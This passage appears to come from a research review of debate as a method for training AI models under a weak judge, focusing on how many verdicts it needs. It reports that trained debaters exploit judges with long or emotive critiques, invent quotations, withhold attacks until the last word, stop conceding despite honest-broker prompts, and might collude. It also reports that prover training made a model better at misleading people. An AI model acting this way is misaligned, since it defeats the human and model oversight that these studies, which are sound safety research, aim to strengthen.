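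The researchers tested the effect of fewer questions by training on a random fifth of the original set. The model trained on true answers then overfit much more, improving more on the training questions than on new ones. For the baseline, the gap between training questions and new ones widened only slightly, and the baseline started exploiting the judge sooner.

This fits the sample-size formulas. If a debater chose among 1,000 stock tricks, the 2,120 questions calculated earlier for 1,000 candidate Proposers would be enough to measure how well each trick works. Learning to solve the problems involves a much larger range of strategies, so it requires more questions. A debater that has learned to fool the judge may therefore be the first to meet a bound on how many sampled questions are needed for high reward to carry over to new ones. To detect this, a developer has to compare the judge's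 verdicts with true answers on at least some questions.

### Why the Responder stopped improving

The Responder's reward levelled off early, and Kenton and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether it could have done better. In both, they froze the Proposer and used the true answers to reward the Responder:

- **Judging.** The Responder earned reward for correctly deciding whether a solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new questions.
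- **Convincing.** The Responder earned reward when it persuaded the judge to give the correct verdict. It improved, but only slowly.

The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers, but had difficulty getting the judge to agree. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes are too noisy, or that the judge rarely changes its first judgment.

Either explanation would mean that learning takes more games. If a sound critique changes the judge's verdict in 2 percent of games instead of 20 percent, detecting its benefit takes about 100 times as many verdicts, by the 1/ε² rule from the first section.

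In ordinary debate, the Responder gets no reward for confirming a right answer. One version of its prompt told it to be an honest broker and to say so when it found no flaws. Early in training it often did, but the reward eventually overrode this instruction. By the end, the Responder rarely conceded, and it attacked sound solutions in the same way as a Responder prompted to argue against every solution.

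### Limits on the critic

In preliminary runs without word limits, critiques became much longer and the Responder won on almost all questions, because the judge tended to believe the longer text. Accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Another group saw similar behaviour from the critic in a concurrent experiment.

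When the Responder almost always wins, verdicts stop being useful to the Proposer. Suppose each vote has a 1 percent chance of favouring the Proposer, whatever the Proposer writes. All eight votes then go against it in about 92 percent of games, and the exceptions are random. More games wouldn't help, because good and bad solutions get the same reward on average.

The word limits prevented this collapse. Runs with 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy, although the Responder became more aggressive at 150 and sometimes dominated. However, a subtle mathematical error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues attribute the Responder's advantage to going second, which lets it adapt its critique to the solution, while the Proposer has to write a solution that holds up against any critique.

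Debate performed no better than the baseline when it allowed draws or when the Responder did not learn. The second result suggests that the Responder has to keep adapting as the Proposer changes. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster exploitation than the baseline, even with the same number of judgments.

### Starting from a dishonest debater

Kenton and colleagues also prompted the Proposer to give wrong answers and make them convincing. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak. With the weaker judge, this happened even when they also prompted the Responder to mislead the judge, although the judge's verdicts were less accurate than usual.

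The result shows that the reward can override a bad instruction. The researchers acknowledge that it is weaker evidence about a model that learned to deceive during earlier training. The prompted model could still solve the problems and only had to start ignoring its prompt, so the winning strategy was easy to find.

Debate also relies on both players trying to win. If two copies of a model share an aim, they could cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues hope to prevent this by starting debate training before the model is misaligned enough to cooperate this way.

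### From final answers to harder questions

In all these experiments, the judge rules only on the final answer, which removes part of debate's theoretical benefit. Even if the Responder finds a faulty step, the final answer may still be right by luck, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In one sample game, the Responder correctly objected that a solution relied on an impossible value, and the judge then wrote several pages of its own calculations before ruling against the Proposer. The accuracy measure has a similar weakness because it counts a right answer with faulty reasoning as a success.

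Mathematics also gives an honest debater an advantage it may not have elsewhere, because a judge can check a line of algebra but has less to check when a question involves taste or conflicting values. The judge and the debaters in this study are closely related models. A person judging a far more capable system might make different mistakes, which the debaters might exploit in other ways.

For questions without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues propose training smaller models with a weak judge, then scoring the results with a stronger judge that was not used in training. This would reveal when the debaters had learned tricks that fool only the weak judge, but it would miss tricks that fool both.

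## Other debate training experiments: what a judgment buys

Kenton and colleagues contrast their run with a concurrent experiment on smaller models, in which Qwen3-30B-A3B learned to play both sides by reinforcement learning on the harder problems in a standard set of competition mathematics. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The Proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training and ended higher than that of a Proposer trained without an opponent, but lower than that of one trained on true answers.

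Meanwhile the judge got worse. In the version where the Responder spoke twice, after about 50 training steps the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions. The Responder had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the last speech, when the Proposer could no longer reply.

Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training compares several solutions to the same problem. A right solution doesn't have to win most of its games, only more of them than a wrong one. Let a be the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones. The number of verdicts needed to detect the difference is proportional to

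[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Suppose the judge at first accepts 60 percent of correct solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones, and later accepts only 15 and 5 percent. Correct solutions are still accepted three times as often as wrong ones, but the value of the formula rises from 2.5 to 17.5, so each verdict provides a seventh as much information as before.

Each training step in the Qwen experiment used 64 problems with eight games each. A run of 100 steps therefore takes 51,200 judged games, at a total cost of about $250. At five minutes per game, a person would need just over two years of full-time work to judge them.

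### Why the two runs look different

Kenton and colleagues suggest saturation as an explanation, because the Qwen model could solve most of the problems and judge most solutions before training. They think this led the other team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from learning to fit its solutions within that limit. A short limit could also encourage bluffing, since a Responder with little room to reason will find fewer real errors. DeepMind's run used harder problems, and the model still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions.

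The results conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind's Responder also dominated the game until the researchers limited the length of its critiques, and it invented quotations when it faced a weakened judge. The Qwen results come from one run per condition, and nobody has varied the task, the reasoning limit and the judge separately. When the Qwen researchers used the debaters' own model as the judge, its verdicts were almost perfect from the start, and the different kinds of training gave similar results.

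### When a critique improves a verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked a judge to label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, with and without a critique, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. They did not train any models. The judge gave each answer one verdict per format, so the formats used the same number of judgments. The table shows the change in the judge's acceptance rates, in percentage points, when it saw a critique as well as the answer.

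| Debaters / judge | Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

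The critique helped in the three pairs where the Responder was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the Responder had almost no advantage. It wasn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairs.

The judge also has to check what the Responder says. In the three successful pairs, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a Responder. With one, it did so in only 16 to 31 percent and mostly summarised the critique instead. The study has only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it can't separate their effects. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report a similar threshold in judge ability in *When does debate help a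 weak judge?* and extend the finding to mathematics.

A simpler prompt or a larger judge can provide some of the benefit of a critique. Elasky and colleagues score judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives right and wrong answers equal weight. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.66 with the answer alone and 0.85 with a critique. A simpler prompt raised the answer-only score to 0.75, which is almost half of the improvement. Using the 122-billion-parameter model as the judge raised the answer-only score to 0.80. Neither change affected the score with a critique.

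Adding rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairs. A second model defending its own answer did not work as well as a critic, and in the weaker of the two pairs tested, it lowered the judge's score.

These results may not hold under debate training. In the successful pairs, the judge's score with a critique was within three points of the Responder's own, so the judge was largely adopting the Responder's judgment. That worked because the Responder could agree with the answer and was not rewarded for winning. A Responder trained in a zero-sum game earns its reward by attacking right answers as well as wrong ones. A developer would therefore have to compare the Responder's and judge's scores again during training, on questions with known answers.

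### What human verdicts are worth

Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people in five experiments. Debate made people more accurate, but when a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Verdicts from the single-adviser setup would give a learner no useful training signal, however many it received.

After a debate, these judges were right 57.6 percent of the time, which gives the honest side a margin of about 15 percentage points. This figure is very uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 judges, which would put the true accuracy between about 47 and 68 percent. At the lower end, training would favour lies. At 68 percent, detecting the honest side's advantage would take about a sixth as many verdicts as at 57.6 percent.

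Weighted voting was 65.3 percent accurate, so by the same formula one group decision is worth about four individual ones. The groups had at least three members, so voting may be no better than having each person judge a separate game. The comparison is rough, because the groups also started out slightly more accurate.

The effect varied among model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by about five and a half percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance.

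### Does the Responder have to learn?

The research group Arcadia Alignment replaced training with best-of-N selection, sampling many outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. An open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, then scored the debates.

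The same scores can simulate any amount of selection up to the size of the pool. If n draws come from a pool of N solutions, the solution with rank r (where N is the best) wins with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With n = 10 and N = 50, the top solution wins 18 percent of the time. The researchers applied the same rule to the critiques, in the opposite direction, which let them strengthen either player without collecting new judgments.

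Without a critique, stronger selection on programming and proof questions made the Proposer win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critique reduced or removed this problem. Selecting the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made no measurable difference overall. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

According to an analysis in a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but using the same critiques to find the strongest one added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. This suggests that extra judgments help more when they cover different critiques of the same answer than when they are used to train a better attacker.

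Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in actual training, where debate with a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The amount of optimisation could explain the difference. Selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions gives the Proposer little chance to discover a fixed critic's blind spots, while thousands of training updates give it many chances. Best-of-N selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't find a trick that works on all of them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges both limits, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger Responder.

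Judging cost much less than debating in this experiment, which is the reverse of debate with human judges. For each question, the debaters' output cost about $500 and the 50,000 scores cost about $3. A person spending five minutes on each score would need about two years to produce them all.

### Verdicts that taught nothing useful

Guan and Hou trace the failure of their prover-estimator training to four assumptions in the theory that did not hold: calibrated probabilities, stable arguments, best responses and a reliable judge. For example, the rewards were only weakly related to whether claims were correct.

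The list describes what went wrong but doesn't show which failure caused the others. It also conflicts with the paper's summary. According to the summary, the agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator, but the Proposer barely changed, so it didn't converge to anything. Guan and Hou sensibly propose, as a next step, measuring how consistently the judge labels the final claims before training on its verdicts. They played three games per claim in each iteration, and all three are wasted if the reward mostly reflects noise.

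In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model with no opponent and a judge that was consistent but easy to fool. The model, a Qwen3 with four billion parameters, answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94 percent of its answers, up from 72 percent, but its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

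Before training, the judge accepted 96 percent of right answers and 65 percent of wrong ones. After training, it still accepted about 96 percent of right answers, but it accepted 91 percent of wrong ones. By the formula above, telling the two apart then took about 13 times as many verdicts. Models from other companies also accepted wrong answers. A panel of three models that accepted an answer only if all three did still accepted 55 percent of the wrong ones.

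Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by making it answer without showing any reasoning. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a less accurate model leaves room for a larger gap. With normal reasoning, the model was right on about 76 to 88 percent of problems and the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

Zhou largely removed the problem by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess. The judge then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, down from 71.9 percent. Just telling it to recompute the answer had not worked. When the judge that committed first also supplied the training reward, it accepted no wrong answers throughout self-play. But this method protects only against errors the judge can avoid by solving the problem itself, and debate is meant for questions the judge can't solve.

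### Two experiments from 2024

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used so few verdicts that people could have supplied them. Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human judgments from two earlier studies.

In each round of training, the researchers trained the model on both sides of 1,252 questions. The model spoke twice per debate and wrote two versions of each speech, which gave four possible endings. Judging each ending once took about 10,000 verdicts per round, or 20,000 over the two rounds. Because the endings shared opening speeches, every four verdicts produced three comparisons for training. At five minutes per verdict, one person could have given all 20,000 in about ten months.

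After training, the model won 82.5 percent of debates against its starting version, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Because the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, the model learned from the verdicts to argue better for a given answer but could not learn from them how to choose the right one.

The study also compared ways of presenting the arguments to the judge:

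| What the judge sees | Verdicts per question | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One side's speeches | 1 | 68% |
| Each side's speeches separately, with the scores averaged | 2 | 72% |
| Both sides' speeches together, without replies | 1 | 75% |
| A debate | 1 | 77% |

Showing both sides at once therefore helped more than adding a second verdict. Letting the debaters answer each other added at most two points, and the researchers found little evidence that refutation influenced the judge.

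*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* needed no human judgments for training, because its grade-school mathematics problems came with answers. The researchers alternated between training a small verifier to recognise right solutions and training a larger model to convince it. The larger model sometimes had to give a convincing right solution and sometimes a convincing wrong one.

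People checked solutions only at the end, under time pressure. As training progressed, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately, so the method also produced a model that was better at misleading people. The helpful solutions were easier to check than those of a model trained only to be correct, but they were correct less often.

### The judging costs compared

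The last column gives the closest available comparison with a similar number of judgments. Several of the counts follow from the published settings.

| Experiment | Judge | Judgments | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen debate training | Llama 3.1 8B | 51,200 games in 100 steps | Answers improved, verdicts got worse | Training without an opponent gave lower accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues, largest code pair | Qwen3.5-35B | 976 per format | Macro-F1 of 0.83 with debate | 0.69 with a one-sided defence |
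| Carro and colleagues | People | 507 in five experiments | Accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% | From 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser |
| Arcadia Alignment | Qwen3.6-35B | 50,000 per question with rebuttals | Critiques usually raised accuracy | Ordinary critiques did about as well as the strongest |
| Guan and Hou | GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 games per claim, up to 120 iterations | No clear learning | Similar fluctuations without training |
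| Zhou | The model itself | Two rounds of self-judging | Accuracy from 21% to 20% | A gain of 3 points when an answer key set the reward |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates* | Fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo | About 20,000 | Judge accuracy up 4 points | No gain from training without an opponent |
| *Prover-Verifier Games* | A learned verifier | No human judgments in training | Solutions easier for people to check | Training on correctness alone gave higher accuracy |

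No study in the table measures how accurate the trained Proposer becomes for a given number of judgments under each method. Kenton and colleagues matched the total number of judgments in one side experiment by reducing the votes per solution from eight to seven, but that experiment compared two ways of training without an opponent.

### An experiment that would measure it

A direct test would fix the number of judgments in advance and compare three uses for them: judging answers alone, judging answers with critiques from a fixed Responder, and judging debates in which the Responder also learns. The questions should be too hard for the judge to solve reliably and have known answers that are withheld from training.

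Each method would get budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 judgments. Every judgment would count towards the budget, including those used to tune the learning rate or choose a checkpoint. Otherwise, a method that needs a lot of tuning would seem to need fewer judgments than it does. The researchers would also record how long each judgment takes, because a debate takes longer to read than an answer.

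The ranking could change with the number of judgments. Training on answers alone reaches its peak sooner, so it may win with 1,000 judgments and lose with 100,000, by which time the Proposer would have learned to exploit the judge. An experiment that tested only one number of judgments would miss this.

Detecting a two-percentage-point difference at around 75 percent accuracy takes about 7,350 test questions per method, but scoring them requires only an answer key. Results also vary between training runs, so each combination needs perhaps five runs. The whole experiment would use about 1.7 million judgments, which is practical only with a model judge. Repeating the smallest budget with human judges would take 15,000 judgments, or about 1,250 hours, and would show whether the model judge had ranked the methods correctly at that scale.
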